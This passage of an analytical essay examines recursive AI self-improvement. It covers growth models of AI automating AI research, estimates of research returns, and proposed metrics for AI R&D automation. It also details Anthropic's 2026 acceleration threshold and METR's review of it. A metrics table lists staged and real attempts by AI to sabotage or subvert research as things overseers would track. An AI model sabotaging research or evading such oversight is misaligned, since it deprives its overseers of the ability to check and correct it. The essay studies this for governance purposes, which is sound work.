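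Good's argument is the classic case for *recursion*, in which AI improves the AI that does the next round of improvement. Its weak point is the word "unquestionably". If the tenth improvement takes a hundred times as much thought as the first, and the machines have become only fifty times as productive by then, progress slows even though machines do all the work. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) raises this objection and adds that the process could also run short of something other than intelligence, such as computers.

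### When progress speeds itself up

A simple growth model shows what Good's conclusion depends on. Let *A* be the quality of AI software, measured by how much it can do with a given amount of computing power, and let *S* be research effort. Software quality then grows at the rate

$$g = \delta\, S^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$$

where *δ* is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent *λ* measures how much extra research speeds things up. It's 1 if twice the effort brings twice the growth rate, and lower if researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent *β* measures how much harder the next improvement gets as the software gets better.

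While people do the research, *S* grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does it, software that is twice as good lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers, so *S* rises in proportion to *A*. Substituting *A* for *S* gives

$$g \propto A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

Progress therefore accelerates only if *λ* exceeds *β*. Each doubling of *A* multiplies the growth rate by 2 to the power *λ* − *β* and divides the time needed for the next doubling by the same factor. In the table, the first doubling takes one month.

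| | *λ* − *β* = 0.2 | *λ* − *β* = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling, compared with the last | 0.87 times as long | 1.15 times as long |
| Tenth doubling | About 9 days | About 3.5 months |
| First ten doublings together | 5.8 months | 20 months |
| All later doublings | Finished before the end of month 8 | Never finished |

In the accelerating case, infinitely many doublings fit into less than eight months. No real system could do this, because a fixed stock of computers can achieve only a limited amount. The exponents must therefore change at some point, and nobody knows how far above today's systems that point is.

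The case where progress slows deserves as much attention, because ten doublings still take less than two years and make the software about a thousand times better. A definition of dangerous AI that requires acceleration would exclude this case, even though few governments could adapt in time.

### Experiments need computers

AI researchers also have to train trial models to find out which ideas work. By one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI used about 90% of its 2024 research computing on experiments and similar work, and only 10% on the final training of its models. A second input to research effort accounts for this:

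$$S = L^{a} E^{1-a}$$

*L* is the labour of people and AI, *E* is the computing power available for experiments, and *a* is the weight of labour. If *E* stays fixed while *L* rises in proportion to *A*, the growth rate is proportional to *A* to the power *aλ* − *β*. In the simpler model, progress accelerated with *λ* = 1 and *β* = 0.8. With the same values here, if labour and experiments have equal weight (*a* = 0.5), the exponent falls to −0.3 and each doubling takes 1.23 times as long as the last. Progress would accelerate only if *a* were more than 0.8.

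Even this formula may be too generous, because it assumes that enough thinking can always make up for a lack of experiments. If researchers can't make progress without experimental results, a million extra AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for them. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how well labour can replace computing power, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

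Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report from the research organisation Forethought, have a good reply to the worry about experiments: better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If doubling the quality of software doubles the number of experiments the same computers can run, then both inputs rise in proportion to *A* and the original condition applies again. This works only if the experiments don't have to grow along with the models. An idea that helps a small model may fail in a large one, so researchers may have to test it at close to full size.

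Some improvements may also be useful only with more training compute. If researchers kept finding methods that help only in ever larger models, AI doing research on a fixed supply of computers would accumulate good ideas it couldn't use. But companies may have found such methods mainly because they were building ever larger models. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers with a fixed supply of computers might look for methods that suit small training runs, as university laboratories already do.

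Time is another constraint, since training a new model can take months. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models this delay with a *reproduction number* like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. The number is the boost that a small improvement gives to later research, divided by the rate at which research gets harder. Small gains grow from one development cycle to the next if the number is above 1 and fade if it is below 1. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a three-month cycle, a gain would take at least five months to double. Doing more research in each cycle would bring the doubling time closer to that minimum, but only a shorter cycle or a higher reproduction number could lower the minimum. Epoch AI has also argued that limits on how much research can run in parallel could delay an explosion.

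Progress could also come in spurts. If a training run splits its computing power equally between two processes and AI can improve only one, even eliminating that process's share would only double the run's efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, such as making existing models run faster, and less with new model designs.

They also describe a METR experiment from July 2026 in which an AI agent tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Human contributors' work costs about $2,500 per 1% speedup. The agent's first improvements cost much less, but its progress had nearly stopped by the time it had spent a few thousand dollars. The result comes from a single run on one problem, but it fits the view that agents quickly use up the easy improvements, which would make extra AI labour much less valuable than the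 simple model assumes.

### Estimates of the exponents

Eth and Davidson combine the two exponents into one number, *r*, which is how many times software quality doubles each time cumulative research doubles. In the growth model, *r* equals *λ*/*β*, so progress accelerates if *r* is above 1. With *λ* at 1, each doubling of software quality takes 63% as long as the last if *r* is 3, and 35% longer than the last if *r* is 0.7.

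Researchers can estimate *r* before AI takes over any research, by comparing past progress with the number of people who worked on it. Epoch AI did this for several fields, and Eth and Davidson collected the results:

| Field | Central estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, by amount of data needed | 1.6 |
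| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |

Image recognition is the closest of these to modern AI, and its range runs from 0.8 to 2.4, so the data don't rule out a slowdown even there. Eth and Davidson raised their estimate to allow for improvements this method misses, such as better training after the main run, and settled on roughly 1 to 4. That is probably too high, because computing power for experiments also grew quickly over the period, and a method that counts only researchers attributes to them progress that bigger computers made possible.

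Cunningham and colleagues include computing power as an input and get a lower figure. Software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, which puts the return to research at about 1, right on the boundary. Because AI doesn't yet do all the research, they then ask how much each improvement in AI adds to research effort. They measure AI with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, and find that progress would sustain its own acceleration if

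$$1 \times e \times 6.5 > 1$$

Here *e* is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the index, and 6.5 is the number of points gained when software efficiency rises about 2.7-fold. The condition holds if *e* is above roughly 0.15, meaning that a model one point better makes a company's research at least 15% more productive. This is the earlier condition in different units, because doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points, and a 15% increase per point roughly doubles research effort over those 4.5 points.

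To see how close AI companies are to the threshold, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. In early 2025, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. By 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported being four times as productive with Claude. Spread evenly over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% per point, well below the threshold.

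The fourfold figure is very likely too high, and faster engineers don't speed up research by the same factor. Both errors make the 9% estimate of the return too high. But an average over sixteen points also hides any recent increase, and the return has probably been rising, so the calculation is better evidence about 2025 than about late 2026.

In a July note for METR (2026), Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham reviewed the reasons an acceleration might not last, including shortages of data and computing power. They found none of the evidence overwhelming and concluded that they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Their conclusion is fair, since the estimates fall on both sides of the boundary.

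These models leave out money, which could also strengthen the feedback. Better AI brings in revenue, which companies spend on chips and data that make AI better still. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulates full automation of software research with only 5% automation in other fields, and finds that growth becomes explosive within six years. The economic loop is slower than the software loop because people have to build factories and power stations, but it eases the shortage of computers that would otherwise hold back software progress.

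### What a doubling of progress would imply

METR reported that Anthropic's AI had started improving about twice as fast overall. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculated that if AI doing research was the whole reason, the researchers must have become far more than twice as fast.

Cotra starts from *effective compute*, which is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. When two quantities multiply, their growth rates add. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, better algorithms have to supply all of the extra growth. Let *s* be the share of the original growth that came from algorithms. To double the total, algorithmic progress has to speed up by a factor of

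$$m = 1 + \frac{1}{s}$$

*m* is 3 if algorithms supplied half the growth and 2.5 if they supplied two thirds. Cotra also estimates it at about 2.5 to 3.

The next step assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally for finding better algorithms, so *a* is 0.5. It also assumes that the supply of experiment compute hasn't sped up. Labour then has to rise by a factor of *m*², or about 6 to 9. Cotra uses a wider range of 4 to 9, to allow for doubts about how large the speed-up is and how much of it comes from AI.

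That would be enough at the start of the speed-up, but a company that makes discoveries faster also runs out of easy ones faster. Its human workforce grows at about the same rate as before, so AI has to provide more and more help to keep progress at the new speed. Cotra estimates, with a lot of uncertainty, that labour would need to increase around tenfold after several months.

Ten times the staff would provide less than ten times the labour, because large teams waste effort on coordination and duplicated work. Cotra compares having ten times the labour to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes in the rest of the world.

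The result depends heavily on the assumption about experiments. Speeding up algorithmic progress 2.5 times would take about 4 times the labour if labour had a weight of two thirds, and about 16 times if it had a weight of one third. As Cotra notes, Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold from internal models, which is some support for the middle of the range. Anthropic had also reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as before AI. In July, METR's Thomas Kwa argued that under standard economic assumptions this implied a gain of more than twofold from coding agents alone.

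Cotra's reasoning gives the size of the speed-up, but not whether it will compound. In the growth model, a single large increase in *S* speeds up progress even if *β* is greater than *λ*, but in that case the gain fades. Cotra's warning that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year applies if the speed-up compounds.

The staff reports allow a rough check for compounding. Going from a fourfold to a twelvefold gain means tripling researchers' productivity. Taken at face value, that would pass the 15% threshold if the newer models scored less than about seven points higher on Epoch's index. However, the fourfold and twelvefold figures are employees' impressions, and people are bad at judging how long a task would have taken without help.

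### Fourteen ways to measure it

Companies could replace much of this guesswork with data. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposed fourteen measures of how far AI has taken over AI research, how fast AI is improving, and whether people can still oversee the work.

| Measure | What it would show | Who could collect it |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on AI research tasks | Whether AI could do the work | Companies and outside evaluators |
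| Trials of AI alone, people alone and mixed teams | Whether people still add anything | Companies and outside evaluators, at some expense |
| Staged attempts by AI to sabotage research | Whether oversight would catch them | Companies |
| Tests for misaligned behaviour | How much oversight AI needs | Companies and outside evaluators |
| Compute needed for a fixed level of performance | How fast software is improving | Companies, or outsiders using existing data |
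| Staff surveys on productivity | Where AI helps, by researchers' own account | Companies, with surveys that outsiders design |
| AI's role in major decisions | Whether AI is choosing research agendas | Companies, reporting to governments in confidence |
| How researchers spend their time | Which tasks people have stopped doing | Companies, using tracking software |
| Defects in AI's work, by level of review | How much gets past the reviewers | Companies, with a lot of effort |
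| Real attempts by AI to subvert research | Whether the need for oversight is growing | Companies, reporting to governments in confidence |
| Number and seniority of researchers | Whether AI is replacing staff | Companies, or outsiders using public sources |
| How companies divide up their compute | Whether AI labour is taking a growing share | Companies and governments; outsiders can estimate it |
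| Computing's share of research spending | Whether machines are displacing wages | Companies, reporting to governments in confidence |
| What AI may do without approval | How much freedom AI has | Companies |

Few of these measures are reliable on their own. Computing's share of spending would rise if AI replaced researchers, but also if chips became more expensive. A company whose researchers have become ten times as productive may well hire more of them, so a growing staff doesn't rule out automation. Chan and colleagues recommend reading the measures together. For example, it would be alarming if AI took part in more major decisions while reviewers were finding more defects in its work.

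Some companies already publish some of this data. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. Without the starting share, outsiders can't tell whether AI labour is now a large part of the company's research or whether the growth looks large only because the share started near zero.

Most of the fourteen metrics measure how much research AI does, but the growth model requires data on whether better AI leads to faster improvement. Two kinds of data from the list would help if companies published them together. Dividing the growth in software efficiency by the growth in all research inputs gives the return to research, although this also requires knowing how much the company spends on each input.

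The effect of a better model on research is harder to measure. A company could give a new model to some randomly chosen teams and the previous one to the rest, with the same amount of compute for everyone, and compare their progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest an easier method, asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. A company could collect these guesses in an afternoon, though they are weak evidence. If doubling the researchers alone would achieve nearly as much as doubling both, experiments aren't the bottleneck.

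### What counts as recursion

Everyone agrees that recursive self-improvement involves AI helping to improve AI, but METR's July note listed three definitions of the term. Some people, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, apply it to any such contribution. Nathan Lambert reserves it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic use it only for AI that has fully automated its own improvement. Whitfill and Cunningham stopped using it as a technical term and wrote about self-sustaining acceleration instead.

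A company can fit one of the three versions but not another. If AI did all of a company's research but each improvement took longer than the last, the company would fit Favaro and Clark's definition but not Lambert's. If people kept choosing the projects while AI sped up everything else enough to cause runaway growth, the company would fit Lambert's definition but not Favaro and Clark's. The loosest version covers both companies, but it also covers a programmer who uses a chatbot to fix a bug in training code, so it's useless as a threshold.

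Salvaggio asks what the "self" in self-improvement refers to. Today's agents are many copies of the same trained model, working mostly on tasks that a program can grade. Someone or something has to supply the signal that defines improvement and change it when it stops being useful. So far, people have done much of this. Salvaggio compares a loop without them to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker, because copies with the same training tend to converge on the same ideas.

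A study from summer 2026 provides some evidence for this. Researchers gave AI agents the questions behind papers submitted to the NeurIPS conference, but not the papers themselves, and the papers' authors graded the results. The agents managed the engineering but didn't use feedback well or recognise when an approach had failed and they should start again.

This is a serious objection to fully autonomous recursion, at least for the agents in that study. It's a weaker objection to recursion in general, because the growth model doesn't require the loop to be closed to outside input. Experiments bring in new information, and a few people could redirect a very large number of agents. In the model, copies that all think alike would lower *λ*, since a thousand agents pursuing one idea add little to what one agent would achieve. This would weaken the feedback but not necessarily end it.

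Burtsev treats the whole research system as the "self", including the people, laboratories and computers. The system can even be larger than one company. Suppose an improvement worth 1 at either of two companies leads to a further 0.7 at that company and, through published papers or staff who change jobs, 0.5 at its rival. Neither company would sustain its progress alone, but if both improve by 1, each gains 1.2 in the next cycle, and the gains keep growing. A regulator who examined the companies separately would find no runaway feedback in either.

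Speed is also a poor guide to self-amplification in Burtsev's model. A company can progress quickly without self-amplification because it keeps buying more computers, so a definition based on speed alone will sometimes give a false alarm. A system that has only just crossed the boundary can look like ordinary progress for some time, so a definition that requires visible acceleration gives late warning.

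The Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, has a programme on governing AI that improves AI. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, the first part of the institute's series, Jackson tries to separate routine AI development from true recursion and to identify which configurations need stronger safeguards. Focusing on configurations makes sense because the same model could be an ordinary coding assistant at one company and run most of the research at another, and a test of the model alone would miss that difference.

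One way to decide whether an improvement counts as the AI's own is to break it into stages. Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, scores how much of the proposing, implementing and validating an AI did by itself, then takes a weighted average. Evaluators run the same tests on the revised system and an unchanged copy, so that they can subtract any change in results that the revision didn't cause.

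However, the average doesn't separate routine work from recursion well. If a person thinks of an improvement, an AI writes all the code and automatic tests approve it, weighting the stages equally gives a score of 67%, even though the AI had no part in choosing what to improve. Requiring a minimum score at each stage would classify this case as routine, but it would also miss a company where people choose the projects and AI speeds up the rest of the work enough to cause runaway progress.

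Evaluators also need to test more than one generation of models. An AI that makes training 10% cheaper has improved AI, but if its successor is no better at finding savings, the improvement doesn't feed back into the research. To detect recursion, evaluators would have to give successive models the same research problems and computing budget, and check whether each model built with AI's help is better than its predecessor at building the next one.

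## Company thresholds and the 2026 test at Anthropic

AI companies have written the second link into their safety policies, as thresholds for how much AI can contribute to AI research before the company has to take further precautions. On 10 November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold. The months before the announcement are a good test of how a route definition works when a company has to apply it to its own research.

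### Three companies' wording

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each set one condition on what AI can do and another on how fast AI is improving. The table paraphrases version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (effective 8 July 2026), the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

| Company | What AI can do | How fast AI is improving |
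|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Replace all the company's research scientists and engineers, at no more than five times the cost | Twice the earlier rate, plausibly because of AI |
| OpenAI ("Critical" level) | Outperform human research scientists | A new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
| Google DeepMind (two "critical capability levels") | Do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | Substantially faster than in the past, because of AI |

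At Anthropic and OpenAI, meeting either condition is enough, while Google DeepMind treats them as two separate levels. OpenAI calls its first condition a leading indicator and its second a lagging one. The labels fit because an agent could outperform OpenAI's scientists for some time before it had produced a new generation of models.

Of the two numerical conditions, Anthropic's gives much earlier warning than OpenAI's. A company whose AI had doubled its pace would meet Anthropic's condition, but it would have to reach five times its original pace to meet OpenAI's. Whether it met Google DeepMind's would depend on what "substantially" means.

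All three compare the present with a past in which people did nearly all the research. Nobody can measure that past again, because no leading company still develops AI without AI's help. If the old rate was unusually slow or badly measured, it distorts every later comparison.

### From a junior researcher to a doubled pace

Anthropic added a threshold for AI research to its policy in October 2024 and split it into two levels in March 2025. AI would reach the lower level, a very narrow labour threshold, if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. It would reach the upper level if it could dramatically speed up the growth of effective compute.

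On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower level, but conceded that ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than the company would have liked (Anthropic, 2026). Two weeks later it rewrote the whole policy. The new threshold was for AI that compresses two years of progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one.

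A company that drops a threshold just as its models approach it invites suspicion, and outsiders did lose an early warning. But the old threshold, which concerned whether AI could replace junior researchers, was a doubtful guide to danger. Replacing all of them might barely speed up progress if the company is short of computers. AI that couldn't do a junior researcher's job might still double the pace by writing code for everyone else. If the main fear is runaway improvement, the pace of progress is a more direct measure of the danger than the number of jobs AI could fill.

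Readers pointed out that the doubling in Anthropic's February wording could refer to overall AI progress or to researchers' productivity. In April Anthropic chose the first meaning, which is much more demanding because researchers have to become far more than twice as productive to double overall progress.

Under the July version, "dramatic acceleration" has two clauses:

- **Rate.** Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities as a whole to improve twice as fast as they would without much help from AI. The comparison is both with the rate the company would expect and with the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models.
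- **Cause.** It is plausible that much of the doubling comes from automating research or engineering, and not from more staff, more compute or generally higher productivity. Continuing the trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

The policy gives an example of the arithmetic. If training compute and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one:

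$$(3 \times 3)^2 = 81$$

If compute still grows only threefold, algorithms have to improve 27-fold in a year, where they used to improve threefold.

The July revision also excluded a case that people had raised in discussion. Suppose a chip shortage would have halved the pace of progress, but AI's contribution doubles it again. The overall pace is unchanged, so the clause isn't met, even though half of all progress now depends on AI. Anthropic reasons that the trend might continue if the slowdown keeps cancelling out AI's contribution. That makes sense for a threshold meant to detect the start of runaway improvement. But it also means that AI could take over much of the research without meeting this clause, and progress could then speed up suddenly when the shortage ended.

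Anthropic acknowledged that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". It had by then changed the wording three times in less than five months.

### February's staff survey

Under the rewritten policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. In the first, published in February 2026, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. The argument relied heavily on evidence that outsiders couldn't see. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, this evidence included internal research tests, monitoring for signs of acceleration, and a survey of employees who used the model.

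METR agreed that the risk was very low but didn't think the report had shown this. The survey was too small and poorly framed, and its answer options were too coarse. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no", which matters in a small survey meant to find out whether anybody would say "yes".

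METR's more important objection was that the argument concentrated on full automation. AI could also be dangerous if it greatly sped up research while people still did part of the work. Surveying employees about whether a model can replace a colleague doesn't address that possibility.

From the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It accepted the conclusion because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and because nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated an important field. The tests are reasonable evidence, but the lack of public reports is weaker evidence because a company could automate its own research for months before anyone outside heard about it.

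METR recommended larger surveys with more detailed answers, and asked Anthropic to report evidence that would give earlier warning.

### August's factor of just under two

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August assessed its models as of 15 July. By then Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code Anthropic merged into its main codebases, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

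A private version that METR read was much less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private version's figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

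"Less than two" was a fair description of the central estimate, but it gave the wrong impression because readers could easily take it to mean 1.3. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative, and it was right, because the uncertainty was far larger than the distance to the threshold. A company reporting on a numerical threshold should publish its estimate with a range, so that readers can see how close the estimate is to the threshold.

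Nobody outside Anthropic had to check the report before publication. Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a formal role in Anthropic's governance, could have requested an external review but had not.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from July's models had been low. But it found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Both judgements can be right, because an early warning threshold is supposed to come before serious danger. The problem is that outsiders learned of the possibility almost four months after the date in question.

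### Eleven weeks inside the company

METR published its acceleration study on the same day. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises how METR carried it out. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. They did not test the unreleased models themselves. METR took no payment, but it used free access to Anthropic's models, mainly to analyse data.

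Most of the evaluators concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies only to well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. The evaluators wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, its models' scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At that rate, scores rise about as much in one year as they previously did in two.

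METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, and it was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. AI still couldn't make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, but researchers told METR they had seen "signs of life".

Much of the reasoning is missing from the public version. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Cotra pointed out that METR's reasons for attributing most of the current speed-up to AI are also missing.

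Anthropic said it made the redactions to protect information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's scaling policy, acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check, according to Brinsa. The justification is awkward but reasonable, because if certain methods do double the pace of AI research, publishing them could spread the acceleration that the threshold is meant to warn about. But a government body could receive the evidence in confidence, so the need to keep it from competitors doesn't explain why no public authority should check it.

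METR controlled its methods and conclusions and could disclose where redactions affected them. It also disclosed some pressures on its independence. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and a colleague without that conflict checked their work. METR also acknowledged that it might lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. Halfway through, Anthropic withdrew from a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and capabilities. METR hadn't yet reached a conclusion on that, so the public knows only that the check didn't happen.

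### Whether the pace has doubled

The rate clause depends on benchmarks, so a route definition that includes it still has the problems of score thresholds. METR warned, for example, that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated.

The 1.9 estimate is too uncertain to show whether the rate has reached 2. If the error follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the confidence interval implies roughly a 40% chance that the true figure is 2 or more. This calculation also assumes that METR chose the right analysis, because the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions, such as a different distribution of task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

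When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do.

Part of the increase may also have been a one-time jump, because Anthropic introduced a larger family of models, Mythos, during the period. Suppose scores had been rising by 15 points a year and the larger models added 14 points once. Scores would rise by 29 points that year, then by 15 again the next. Such a jump could itself be dangerous, but it wouldn't mean that progress had sped up.

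Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that a jump with no change in the trend was a defensible reading of the public models alone. METR's study added unreleased models that continued to improve quickly afterwards, which makes a pure jump unlikely, though a jump could still be part of the explanation. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, had an AI redraw METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before, fit the data quite well. The exercise was informal and used few data points, two of which were probably versions of models already on the graph.

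| Estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Opus 5.5's system card, about late September | At least 1.5 |
| A later system card, for a Haiku model | About 1.7 |
| METR, main analysis of benchmark scores | 1.9 |
| METR, range across other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, with all developers' models | 1.4 |
| dprkay, allowing for a jump at Mythos | 1.63 |
| METR, overall judgement with redacted evidence | About 2 |

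The first two figures come from Mowshowitz and appeared in system cards, the documents companies publish about a new model's abilities and risks. Most of the public estimates are below 2. METR's overall judgement is slightly higher than its main benchmark estimate, and outsiders can't tell how much of the difference is due to the redacted evidence.

Anthropic's rule also requires a stricter comparison than METR made. METR compared the last year with the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025. The rule requires twice the *fastest* rate of improvement sustained over an extended period without much help from AI. If Anthropic improved unusually slowly before October 2025, as METR thought possible, the speed-up over its fastest earlier period would be smaller than 1.9.

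Well-specified tasks also don't cover "AI capabilities as a whole". If models are improving twice as fast at problems with gradable answers but no faster at choosing research questions, it isn't obvious whether the clause holds. Naam found a reason for doubt in OpenAI's internal research tasks. From June to October, the length of the real tasks that OpenAI's models could complete grew much more slowly than extrapolations from benchmarks had predicted.

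The estimates still point to some acceleration. All those in the table are above 1, and the speed-up was larger than some well-informed people had expected. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. But the public data can't distinguish a rate of 1.6 from a rate of 2, and Anthropic's rule treats these very differently.

### Whether AI is the cause

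Benchmark scores can't show whether the clause about cause is met, because they would be the same whatever had produced them. METR had to look at what had changed inside the company and judge how much each change mattered.

Interviews gave METR some direct evidence. One researcher said that some experiments had once not seemed worth the day or two of work they needed, but that staff now tried far more ideas with AI's help. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speed-up. Anthropic's employees disagreed about how much of it came from AI. They also voted with emoji in informal Slack polls on how much faster the best internal model made them, but METR rightly treated these polls as very loose evidence.

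In November, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist made the best public argument against AI as the main cause, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. On Epoch's index, the industry's best scores began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. That speed-up came from OpenAI's models, and Anthropic's showed nothing similar at the time. Anthropic's own speed-up came in late 2025 and was about the same size.

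Each company therefore had one doubling, and the two came about a year apart. Nobody attributed OpenAI's doubling to AI doing research, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough to do it. Anthropic may simply have adopted large-scale training for reasoning later than OpenAI. This might also help explain why METR's estimate fell to 1.4 with all developers included, since the rest of the industry had already sped up during the comparison period.

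METR accepted part of this argument. It thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large role in late 2025, and attributed only the *current* speed-up mainly to AI. AI may now be sustaining faster progress that something else started, but the continued pace doesn't prove this, since OpenAI's scores also kept rising at their new rate after the 2024 change. Deciding between the two explanations would require evidence about where the recent improvements came from, and Anthropic redacted METR's evidence on this.

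Still, the cause clause is easy to meet, because AI's contribution only has to be *plausibly* substantial. If the overall pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace would have risen only about 20% without it. If AI's true share were 40%, half of METR's guess, the pace would have risen 60% without AI, but many people would still call AI's contribution substantial. Showing that the clause isn't met would take good evidence that AI had contributed very little, and nobody has published any.

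The last part of the clause requires that continuing the trend seem likely to produce even greater acceleration. This is harder to judge because it depends on whether the feedback compounds, which depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find and whether experiments are a bottleneck. Mowshowitz read METR's report as finding no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. But the analysis of the bottlenecks is redacted, so the public cannot check METR's conclusion.

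### Met, but not by any current model

In early November, before METR's documents came out, Anthropic said in an amended prospectus for its planned public share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

On 6 November Cotra, who works at METR but had not taken part in its study or seen the redacted material, went further. Based on the public version and the wording of the policy, Cotra concluded that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the threshold, because the pace was about twice as fast as before and AI was probably the cause. Cotra called the study the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years, more important than the attack on Hugging Face.

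Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, on 9 November. It did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, it amended the prospectus again and announced that the threshold had been met. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the decision rested on "what we expect from future models" and the overall rate of progress, not on what the company had observed in current models.

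As Zinner observed, both statements can be true, although they look contradictory. The system card assessed one model, while the prospectus was about the direction of the company's research. The policy allows for both because its rate clause covers a doubling that Anthropic either observes or expects.

The disagreement with Cotra was therefore short, and by 10 November both held that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Cotra relied on what had happened over the past year, whereas Anthropic relied on what it expected to happen. If Cotra is right, Anthropic's announcement was late, because in METR's data the faster progress began around October 2025, thirteen months earlier. The announcement was an advance warning, as a leading indicator should be, if Anthropic is right.

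The public evidence is too weak to confirm Cotra's reading, because a measured speed-up of 1.9 relative to an average period isn't clearly a doubling of the fastest earlier rate. It also doesn't justify much confidence that Anthropic was still below the threshold in July. Anthropic was right to announce the crossing without waiting for a clearer measurement. A false alarm would mainly lead to extra security and more reporting, and by the time the data were conclusive, much of the acceleration would already have happened.

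But when a company decides based on its own expectations, outsiders can't check the forecast, because it concerns models that don't yet exist. Under the same wording, a less candid company could say it expects slower progress and so stay below the threshold. The rule gives early warning only if the company is willing to apply it against its own interests.

Anthropic made its clearest public statements about the threshold in the prospectus for its upcoming share sale. The sale may have encouraged that clarity, because companies can face legal claims if they mislead investors about important risks, whereas the August report was part of a voluntary policy.

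### What follows from crossing it

In March 2025, each level of Anthropic's threshold had its own required safeguards. The current policy instead lists what Anthropic plans to do:

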